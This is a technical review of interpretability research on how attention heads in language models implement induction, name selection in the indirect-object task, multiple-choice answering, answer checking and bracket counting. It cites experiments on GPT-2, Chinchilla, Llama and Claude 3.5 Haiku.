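Parroting resembles the standing preference for names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both cases, the head attends more to a type of earlier token without comparing it with the current one. Names are likely to recur in a text after they first appear, so a preference for names could be a form of parroting, but nobody has tested this link between the two models.

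The final step added 18.3 percentage points, but this gain doesn't measure parroting's share of the head's behaviour, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added these routes last and the gain might have been different in another order. The routes also give the head the identity of the token it attends to, which it could use for other rules. More than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, and the paper says the heads may do other things.

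### How much of the earlier text has to match?

Matching a single token is often not enough to identify the right continuation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many different nouns can follow "the" in the same text, so a model needs more context to choose among them. Names pose the same problem. If a story mentions both "Cousin Mary Ann" and "Aunt Mary Sue", a match on "Mary" leads to both "Ann" and "Sue", while a match on "Aunt Mary" leads only to "Sue".

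GPT-2 small has separate heads for these two kinds of match. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared two induction heads in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. The features most closely tied to 5.1 responded when at least two tokens in a row were repeating. The researchers then tested the difference between the heads without using these features.

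Head 5.1 gave the correct token less than 0.3 of its attention on random sequences with only one repeated token before the answer, but over 0.7 with two or more. Head 5.5 gave it about 0.7 after a single repeated token. When the researchers replaced the earlier of two matching tokens with a random one in real text with longer repeats, head 5.1's attention to the correct token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43.

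Head 5.5 therefore follows a simpler rule that uses less of the context, and 5.1 follows a stricter version. The two rules give the same result whenever the only earlier match is also a long one. The standard test with a repeated random sequence doesn't distinguish them, because every match is a long one after the first token or two of the second copy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found longer matches in both of their induction heads, so the difference between the heads in GPT-2 small is not universal.

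### Matching by meaning or sound

Some heads copy by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. If a phrase containing "windowpane" repeats, a token head attends to "window", the word's first token, while a concept head attends to "ane", its last token, where the model has information about the whole word.

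Researchers found concept heads by copying each head's output from one prompt into another and checking whether it raised the probability of a token two steps ahead. A head that does this must carry information about more than the next token. The highest-ranked concept heads and token heads overlapped little, though one of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words.

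Removing the top concept heads made that model worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the top token heads, it failed to copy nonsense. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model gave a close paraphrase. The results were similar in two of the other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

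The model could still copy ordinary English words after either group of heads was removed. Feucht and colleagues also measured attention in the intact model and found that both kinds of head attended to the repeated text, in different ways. This suggests that both were involved in the copying, which the removals alone don't show.

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches tokens by sound. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The largest QK term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted another line break, copying as an ordinary induction head would, but without needing an earlier copy of the same token.

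The same head also performed standard induction, attending from the "'m" of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". The usual induction score averages a head's attention over exact repeats, so it would count this behaviour but miss the rhymes. The breakdown of the rhyming match comes from a single pair of tokens, so it explains that example better than how often the head uses sound in general.

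Other induction heads in the same model matched words with their translations, words with their opposites, and the first item of one list with the first item of another. Some matched "aunt" with "uncle". At the final "Aunt" of a prompt about Aunt Sally and Uncle Tom, such a head could attend to "Tom" while still doing a form of induction.

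## How does GPT-2 choose between two names in a sentence?

GPT-2 small chooses between two names by marking the one that has appeared twice and steering its name-copying heads away from it. Wang and colleagues found this using the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model has to supply "Mary" at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". These heads copy almost any name they attend to, so the broad rule "attend to names" is part of the core circuit in this case. Later studies found that the marking relies partly on a shortcut, and that some of the signals change with the order of the names.

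### The circuit on one sentence

A person could solve the example by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occur twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out these three steps.

The process begins at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads get the same information by attending, with the help of previous-token heads, from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". An ordinary induction head would then raise the logit of "went", but here later heads use the output to identify "John" as a repeat and locate its first occurrence.

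The remaining steps happen at the last token, "to". S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject", the person who gives) attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51, and copy this information to "to". It then becomes part of the query of the name movers, three heads that attend to earlier names and copy them. This makes the name movers attend less to "John", and they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. Negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss from confident mistakes.

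| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at a token which token came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to names and copy them to the output |
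| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over when a researcher removes the name movers |

The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0. Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention is weaker or spreads to other tokens. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests predictions about the effects of interventions, treats the circuit's three groups of name movers as a known mechanism. The circuit may not be the only one for the task, since Chen and colleagues found alternatives with little overlap.

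The full model preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, 87% of the average logit difference remained. The 116% mentioned earlier for a published IOI circuit came from a different kind of ablation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measured a logit difference of 3.73 on its own prompts, and the model preferred the right name every time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, possibly because it scored the answers more strictly.

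The circuit consists of 26 attention heads and no MLPs, but Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running during their tests of it. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how information about the names moves through the sentence, but not everything the model does with that information.

### A broad rule inside the core circuit

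To test whether the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the model's activity at a name token and passed it through a head's copying weights, as if the head had attended only to that name. They checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. The copying step doesn't depend on which name is the right answer.

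The choice between the names must therefore come from the attention. Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers with the signal from sentences about three unrelated people. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". When they removed all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, its logit difference dropped to 0.24, nearly a tie.

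Attending to any name is a heuristic because it ignores who is giving and who is receiving. On its own, it would be right about half the time on this task. The S-inhibition heads don't produce an answer on their own either, since they work by changing where the name movers attend. Removing the name movers, which follow the heuristic, would also remove the main route by which the general solution reaches the output. In BERT, too, the rest of the solution needed the output of the heuristic heads.

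Franco and colleagues found the preference for names in the attention scores. In the prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", five MLPs and an early attention head added a signal labelled "proper noun" to "Justin". The final "to" carried a matching signal, and this match increased the attention from name movers 9.9 and 10.0 to "Justin". The same match appeared in a prompt where the correct name came second.

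"Daniel" is also a proper noun, so this match probably can't decide between the two names. It can still draw attention away from the other words, while the signal from the S-inhibition heads determines which name gets that attention. Two rules are therefore likely at work in one head on one prompt. The evidence covers only one typical prompt for each order of the names, and Franco and colleagues call their machine-written labels suggestive but not conclusive.

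On the same prompt, some other heads apply the any-name rule separately, without the correction. Wang and colleagues examined the backup name movers before removing anything and found that two of them, 10.2 and 11.9, attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both. Because these heads raise the logits of both names, they contribute little to the logit difference.

### Two signals for avoiding "John"

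The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name itself, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs, or the position of the first "John", so that the name movers attend less to whatever name is there.

Wang and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by running the model on an altered sentence, saving the outputs of the S-inhibition heads and inserting them into the original run. For example, swapping the two names in the first clause keeps "John" as the repeated name but changes where it first appears. The table shows their changes applied to the Mary and John sentence. The logit differences are averages over their dataset, and a positive number means that the model, on average, favoured the right answer to the original sentence.

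| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John ..., John gave | Right | Right | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Tom ..., Tom gave | Right | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary ..., Mary gave | Right | Wrong | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary ..., John gave | Wrong | Right | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Alice ..., Tom gave | Wrong | Unrelated | −1.96 |
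| When Mary and John ..., Mary gave | Wrong | Wrong | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and position matters more. When they conflict, the model follows the position signal, even if that leads to the wrong name. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all six results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here the position variable is 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the name variable is 1 if right, 0 if unrelated and −1 if wrong. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

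The experiment changed each signal while holding the other fixed, so it is stronger evidence for two rules on the same prompt than a list of signals would be. The two rules also have partly different sources. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, they got at least 88% of the drop caused by changing it in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the names in the duplicate-token and induction heads' outputs caused less than 8%. The name signal probably comes more directly from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to it.

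### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues did not work out what the position signal represents. They expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding text at the start of the prompt made almost no difference. Kissane and colleagues later found that it represents whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the output of the attention layer containing three of the induction heads into features, then removed the features one at a time. Removing any one of three features noticeably reduced the logit difference between the two names. All three responded to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

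Kissane and colleagues also tested the idea without using these features. They replaced the outputs of the two attention layers with induction heads, at the second "John", with outputs from a different prompt. That prompt had other names, extra text at the start and more text between the two mentions of the repeated name, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

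Distance isn't the main signal, since changing it in the first test had little effect. The signal also isn't simply "first name" or "second name", because "alongside" leaves the order of the names unchanged. The 43% that remains could mean that the model treats "alongside" a little like "and", or that it has another cue for order.

All 15 sentence patterns in Wang and colleagues' dataset join the two names with "and", so this cue always works there. It would not help with "Mary met John at the store, and John gave a drink to", where both names first appear before "and", though the name signal should still work. The stronger of the two signals is therefore a heuristic, even though it comes from heads in the core circuit.

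### When both names occur twice

The three-step account predicts that if the model rules out every repeated name, it will have no answer left for sentences in which both names occur twice.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives something. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence was about John, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the errors came from repeating "Mary" rather than from the extra text. Even with "Mary" repeated, the model still favoured the right name about three times out of four.

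Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined how this is possible in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They made 200 ordinary prompts, 200 that mention the right name twice and 200 that mention it three times. To mention Mary twice, for example, they inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". The table gives the average logit differences.

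| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues report that the model's preference for the right name is about 89% when that name appears twice. This figure seems to be the average logit difference converted into a probability between the two names, not a count of right answers. It therefore isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' count, which also used different extra sentences.

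The published circuit did better than the model, with near-perfect accuracy on prompts its own algorithm shouldn't be able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit. The published circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but not from the second "Mary", because "Mary" occurs only once in an ordinary prompt. The test ablates all connections outside the circuit, so the heads can't detect the second "Mary" as a repeat, and this lets the circuit choose the right name. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

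The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives more than twice as much to "John". The other three S-inhibition heads already favour "John" in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually gets the right answer without ablation.

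Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit from scratch on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections, and the new ones needed only 10 more when the right name appeared twice and 20 more when it appeared three times. Through these added connections, the extra mentions of "Mary" mark her name as a repeat, which makes the circuit worse at the task but closer to the full model. In both cases, the circuit's logit difference is about 77% of the model's. The model thus seems to use the same heads to mark both names as repeats, rather than switch to a different set.

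How GPT-2 chooses between two names that are both marked as repeated is less clear. Both the model and the new circuit did better when the right name came first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first, is a decision point. But in the circuit as described, extra attention to the first "Mary" should help mark that name as repeated and make the right answer less likely. The head's preference therefore doesn't explain the advantage by itself, and they leave the details to future work.

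In every prompt in the table, the giver, "John", is also the last name before "gave". A rule that avoids the most recent name would therefore solve them all, and it would fit the three S-inhibition heads that favour the second "John". These prompts can't distinguish that rule from one that identifies the giver.

### One circuit for each prompt

Wang and colleagues looked for a single circuit by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. Franco and colleagues instead traced circuits one prompt at a time. They built 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and used those that the model got right.

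Researchers call the two orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. The Mary and John sentence is ABBA, because it should continue with "Mary". The sentence would be BABA if its first clause began "When John and Mary".

To compare two circuits, Franco and colleagues listed the connections in each one, together with the direction in the receiving head's query-key weights that each connection used. They calculated the distance between the two lists as:

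distance = 1 − (items in both lists / items in either list)

They then grouped the prompts whose circuits were most similar. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups for the different wordings. Across the models they studied, the groups were harder to see when they compared only the heads and MLPs in each circuit. Much of the difference is therefore in what the components pass to one another.

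Name mover 9.9 is the clearest example. It appeared in the typical circuits for both name orders, but the signals feeding its query in one order pointed partly opposite to those in the other. Head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both orders.

In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads added a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly". S-inhibition head 8.6 added the same signal at "to", and the match made head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". Head 8.6 therefore helped to promote the right name as well as suppress the wrong one. In an ABBA prompt, the right name is the first of the pair, so this signal can't identify it. The labels for ABBA prompts were vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

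Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 uses distinct mechanisms for the two orders. No prompt can have both orders, so the model would be using different rules on different prompts. But Kissane and colleagues' finding allows another reading, in which the model follows one rule, "choose the name on the other side of 'and' from the repeated one". This rule picks the second name in a BABA prompt and the first in an ABBA prompt. The signals for the two orders would then stand for "the second name" and "not the second name", and would naturally point in opposite directions. If this reading is right, reversing the ABBA signal into head 9.9 should have much the same effect as the BABA signal.

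The grouping also doesn't show that each prompt uses only one rule. The "proper noun" match occurred in both orders, alongside the signals specific to each order. The tracing method stops once attention falls below a threshold, so it can miss a weaker rule that was also active.

The split by name order does not hold for all language models. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more. For example, in one prompt two people "were commuting to the station", so "to" occurs twice. An extra head became active at the final "to", apparently marking it as the one that introduces the recipient. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not group cleanly by either order or wording.

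Franco and colleagues also traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language.

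## How do models find the right option in a multiple-choice question?

Models seem to answer a multiple-choice question by settling on an option and then looking up its letter. Some attention heads attend to the right option or its letter, while others attend to all the letters alike or always to the same one, much as some heads in GPT-2 attend to any name. Researchers understand how models look up the letter better than how they settle on the option. They don't yet know whether a model marks an option as correct while reading it or compares the options with the question at the end.

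### Four kinds of head in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used questions on six topics that the model handles well from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with options A to D.

Giving the right letter is a different skill from knowing the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model scored 26% on MMLU, about chance, when it had to give the letter, and 32% when the researchers evaluated it on the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% with letters and 65% with text. It was also the only one of three sizes to beat chance on a test that asked which option repeated a given token. Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied how the model gets from an answer to its letter, rather than how it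 knows the answer.

The researchers measured how much each component's output directly adds to the logit of the right letter, compared with the average it adds to all four letters. Thirty-two attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 components from one prompt into another with a different right answer, the model mostly gave the first prompt's letter.

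The heads fell into four groups, although the boundaries between them are not sharp:

| Kind of head | What it attends to from the last token |
|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The letter of the right option |
| Uniform | All the letters, about equally |
| Single-letter | Mostly one fixed letter, whichever option is right |
| Amplification | The last few tokens, perhaps to strengthen an answer already present there |

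A correct-letter head could solve the task in general once earlier components have identified the right option. Most single-letter heads could not do so alone, because their attention doesn't change with the answer and the information at one letter usually isn't enough to identify the right option. The letter D is an exception because it comes after the first three options, so the model may have stored there whether one of them was correct. Lieberum and colleagues also suggest that several single-letter heads could solve the task together.

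The presence of uniform and single-letter heads on the list is puzzling. A head that raised all four letters equally would score zero on this measure. A head that always raised "A" would score well when A was right and badly otherwise, which also averages to zero if each letter is right equally often. Either these heads copy different information depending on the answer, even though their attention looks the same, or the 128 questions in the measurement were not balanced across the letters.

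The measure also leaves out components that help the model answer with a letter rather than some other word. Lieberum and colleagues found several of these in exploratory work but did not pursue them. Most of the 13 MLPs on the list also contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and little or even negatively when others were.

### Which item in the list?

Correct-letter heads get their information from heads in earlier layers that Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers. Content gatherers attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text and copy information that changes the correct-letter heads' queries. The most important one, head 18 in layer 24, had a small direct effect on the answer but a very large total effect, because it works through later heads, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2.

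To see what the correct-letter heads match on, the researchers split each query and key into an average over many prompts and a difference from that average:

query = average query + query difference

key = average key + key difference

The score is then the sum of four products. Only the product of the two differences contained much information about which letter was right. The researchers suspect that the average query raises the score of any option letter, since these heads attend to almost nothing else. If so, each head combines a general preference for option letters with a match for the right one, much as heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku combine "any name" with "name of an aunt or uncle".

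Reducing the differences to three dimensions didn't make the heads less effective. In this space, the keys of the four letters sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner of the right answer. Three dimensions are enough for any head to separate four items, so the small number doesn't show whether the head matches an item's place in the list or the letter itself.

Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the separators between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, attention based on the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

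For random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter, which weakens the match. The researchers conclude that the heads use something like "second item in a list", together with something specific to A, B, C and D. They also consider the simpler explanation that the model has a single list feature, which is weaker for labels that were rare in training. The position of the letters in the text can't explain much because it varied between prompts.

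Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found another sign that models default to the usual letters. They studied three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and converted each layer's activity into probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When the options had the labels Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of two of the models, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, though none of these letters was a label in the prompt. Both models then switched abruptly to the right symbols, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen.

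A rule such as "the second option is B" is a heuristic that works for most quizzes but fails when the options have unusual letters. The late switch suggests that a separate process reads the actual labels. Patching experiments in Olmo support this. With the usual letters, patching layer 24 was enough to change the answer, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. With the unusual letters, only patching from layer 29 onwards reliably changed the answer to the new symbol.

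Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably affected the letters, and that some of these heads raised particular letters more than others. Olmo's MLPs mostly raised all the options together. In Chinchilla, most of the MLPs that Lieberum and colleagues selected raised some letters more than others, but this difference may come from their measure, which would have excluded MLPs that raised every letter equally.

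Option labels also affect attention in models that read images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four heads in Qwen2.5-VL that consistently single out an option label, whichever set of labels the prompt uses, though how strongly they do so varies with the set.

### A mark for the correct answer

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. They expected the model to copy "B" to the token "1945" and mark that token with a "correct answer" feature. Heads at the end of the prompt could then use that feature to locate the token and copy "B" from it, which would lead later heads to attend to the letter itself.

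QK attribution supported the part about the mark. In the heads that carried the information about B, "correct answer" features on the key side raised the attention score by pairing with the query-side bias, which makes these heads favor correct answers by default. They also paired with features that are active when the model needs to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens that preference.

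The researchers then suppressed "correct answer" features on the key side at the tokens for option B and added them at the tokens for A, which moved the answer from B to A. Adding them at the tokens for C instead moved it to C. This is good evidence that the mark influences the choice, at least on this prompt. It doesn't show exactly where the mark is, because the tokens changed for each option ran from the start of its text to the start of the next option's text, and so included the next option's letter.

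It is less clear how the model identifies 1945 as correct than how it uses that information. The "correct answer" features seemed to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because much of the input from other tokens came through the autoencoders' error.

A model can mark the right option and still answer incorrectly. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary evidence that when the user appears to have a harmful purpose, a competing pair of features can lower the same heads' attention to the right option, even though the mark is usually still stronger on that option.

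Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for a similar mark in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a model would choose an option from its activity at the line break after that option. A probe trained on school science questions worked almost perfectly on a task where the model had to pick the colour named in the question. The colour task is easy to solve by spotting a repeated word, so it is weaker evidence of a general signal of correctness than the science questions.

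Swapping the probe's reading between the right option and a wrong one tests whether the model uses this information. In Llama, the swap produced 87% of the full change in the chosen letter's logit when the two prompts differed in their labels, and 75% when they differed in the order of their options. In Qwen, the figures were 45% and 38%. Matching the options by content instead produced an effect close to zero in three of the four cases and a negative effect in the other.

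Wong and colleagues conclude that the reading is partly tied to the option's label. But matching by content should change little, because it mostly gives the right option a mark it already has. The results therefore also fit a mark that only indicates which option is correct, like the kind found in Claude.

The model seems to identify the winning option before its letter. Just after the last option, a probe could tell the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the labels but kept the options in order, the same probe still identified the position at that point, but not the new letter. The letter became readable only near the end of the prompt. Changing the probe's reading of the winner had almost no effect until the last token, an opening bracket, so the earlier readings do not show that the model uses this information that early.

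### Heads that select an option by its content

Some attention heads can indicate the right option more reliably than the model's own answer does. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) call these select-and-copy heads in *Listening to the Wise Few*. The researchers compared each head's query at the last token with its key at the line break after each option, and counted the option with the largest dot product as the head's choice. They left out the adjustment for position in the text, so this score can differ from the head's actual attention.

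The best head was chosen using 5% of the questions in each dataset and tested on the rest. The results below are for prompts without worked examples.

| Model and dataset | Model's own accuracy | Best head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 29.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) | 33.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 59.7% | 56.7% |

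The smaller models gained the most, and a single head did slightly worse than the largest models on MMLU. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that MMLU depends more on general knowledge, whereas the head compares the meaning of the question with that of the options. The gains suggest that later layers sometimes lose or override a good choice made in the middle of the model.

Even if a head picks the right option, that doesn't prove the model uses its choice. To test this, the researchers set the outputs of ten such heads to zero in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell sharply on most datasets, sometimes below chance, which suggests that the heads contribute to the answer. Zero ablation can give noisy results, so the size of the drop only roughly indicates how much they contribute.

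The two most reliable heads in Llama 2 7B had opposite biases, one towards A and D and the other towards B and C. Each seems to combine a match on content with a preference for certain options. If the model adds their outputs, the preferences could partly cancel while the evidence for the right option accumulates.

These heads attend to the end of an option's text, whereas Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attend to its letter. In Tulchinskii and colleagues' tests, scores at the letters were almost useless unless the prompt contained worked examples, and then different heads gave the best results. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that also attend mainly to the options' content. They copy a compact code for the selected option, which makes them more like content gatherers than correct-letter heads. Heads that attend to content may choose the option, and heads that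 attend to letters may then find its letter.

### When the options come first

A model can mark an option as correct at that option's tokens only if the question comes earlier in the prompt, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the prompt lists the years before asking when World War II ended, the model processes "1945" before the question and can't mark it as correct there.

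Some questions cause the same problem even in the usual order. If a prompt asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't judge the first hand until it has read the second.

A researcher informally tested this objection on Meta's Llama 3 models, placing the question either before or after the options. The main comparison covered three pairings of a model and a question type, each with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, answered 98.6% of school science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first.

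In all three cases, nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects on the answer whether or not the options came first, and the ranking of the top heads didn't change. Since a mark on the option is impossible when the options come first, the researcher argues that these models probably rely mainly on something else in both orders.

The researcher cautions that the results cover only one family of models and that a mark could still help with some questions. The list of heads includes only those with large direct effects, so it could miss heads that act through other heads. The same heads might use a mark in one order and different information in the other.

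The point about direct effects matters because Lieberum and colleagues found that the content gatherer most important to Chinchilla's choice had only a small direct effect. Correct-letter heads would probably appear on the list in both orders, regardless of how the earlier heads had chosen the option.

The choice of the three cases also favours the objection, because it leaves out models that need the question first. In one excluded case, accuracy fell from 91.6% with the question first to 55.2% with the options first. A mark for correct answers might matter most in cases like this.

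Models could also find the answer at the end of the prompt, by comparing each option with the question. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a content gatherer's query summarises the question and that the end of each option summarises that option, so the head can pick the best match. This would work whether the question comes before or after the options. It would also fit the select-and-copy heads, whose scores compare the end of the prompt with the end of each option.

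One head could use both rules, since a match with the question and a mark of correctness would add to the same score. Researchers could separate the two by removing the "correct answer" features from a prompt with the question first and checking whether the head still finds the right option. If it does, and also finds the right option when the options come first, matching alone is probably enough.

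### Checking an answer without working it out

Claude 3.5 Haiku's concordance and discordance heads make a direct comparison of this kind. For the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", they compare the colour with the fruit. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the prompt, but found no clear evidence of that.

If the color fits the object, concordance heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" and turn what they read there into a feature for plausible properties of things. This feeds into "correct answer" features and then into "Yes". If the prompt says "red", discordance heads attend to "banana" instead and produce a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No". The answer depends on which heads attend to "banana". The features they read there differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a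 way that explains the different answers.

The heads' weights support this account, and analyzing them doesn't require a feature dictionary. In concordance heads, the eigenvalues of the combined query-key matrix are mostly positive, so a property shared by two tokens tends to increase attention between them. In discordance heads, the eigenvalues are mostly negative, so a shared property tends to reduce attention.

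The same heads seem to check sums. Claude answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the query contains features for numbers that are five apart. These features raise the score of "5" in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads. They have the opposite effects on "6". The model seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and check whether the second number is 5, without first working out 18 + 5.

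Whether this is a heuristic depends on how precise those features are. If they respond only when two numbers differ by exactly five, the check is as reliable as doing the addition. If they respond to any numbers in a series that goes up in fives, the check might also accept "18+5=28". In either case, the model might still be doing the addition despite the lack of clear evidence for it, because the features don't capture all of the model's activity.

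Kamath and colleagues found that moderate changes to the colour features in these heads' queries were enough to switch the banana answer to "No". The changes made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more to it. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to reverse an answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

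Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it. For example, a person can tell that 24 × 4 = 1023331 is false from the size of the answer alone, and can reject any odd answer without multiplying.

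A general tendency to answer "No" could produce the same asymmetry, and interventions on different sets of heads are not strictly comparable in strength. Statements that fail only one check would help distinguish these explanations. For example, 24 × 4 = 97 is about the right size but odd, and 24 × 4 = 1000 is even but far too large. If different heads perform different checks, different concordance heads should stop attending in each case.

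## Do heuristics outside the circuit explain a model's mistakes?

Heuristics can explain some of a model's mistakes, but researchers have traced only a few cases in detail. When models miscount closing brackets in code, some of their attention heads favour the right answer, but less reliable heads seem to outweigh them. In the IOI task, published circuits choose the right name on most of the prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong one. Those errors must depend on parts of the model that the circuits leave out, though it is unclear whether those parts implement heuristics.

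### Counting closing brackets

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on lines of Python code. A typical prompt is the comment "#print the string 819", followed by "print(str(str(819" on the next line. The correct continuation is three closing brackets. All seven models have single tokens for runs of one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to pick one of four tokens in a single step.

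The models almost never failed when they needed one or two brackets, but several failed completely at three or four. To find out why, the researchers scored each attention head by itself. They converted its output directly into logits, without adding any other component's output, and checked which of the four bracket tokens had the highest logit. They counted a head as accurate for a given number of brackets if it ranked the correct token highest on at least 70% of the prompts that needed that number.

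| Model | Model's accuracy, three brackets | Model's accuracy, four brackets | Heads accurate for one number only | Heads accurate for two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
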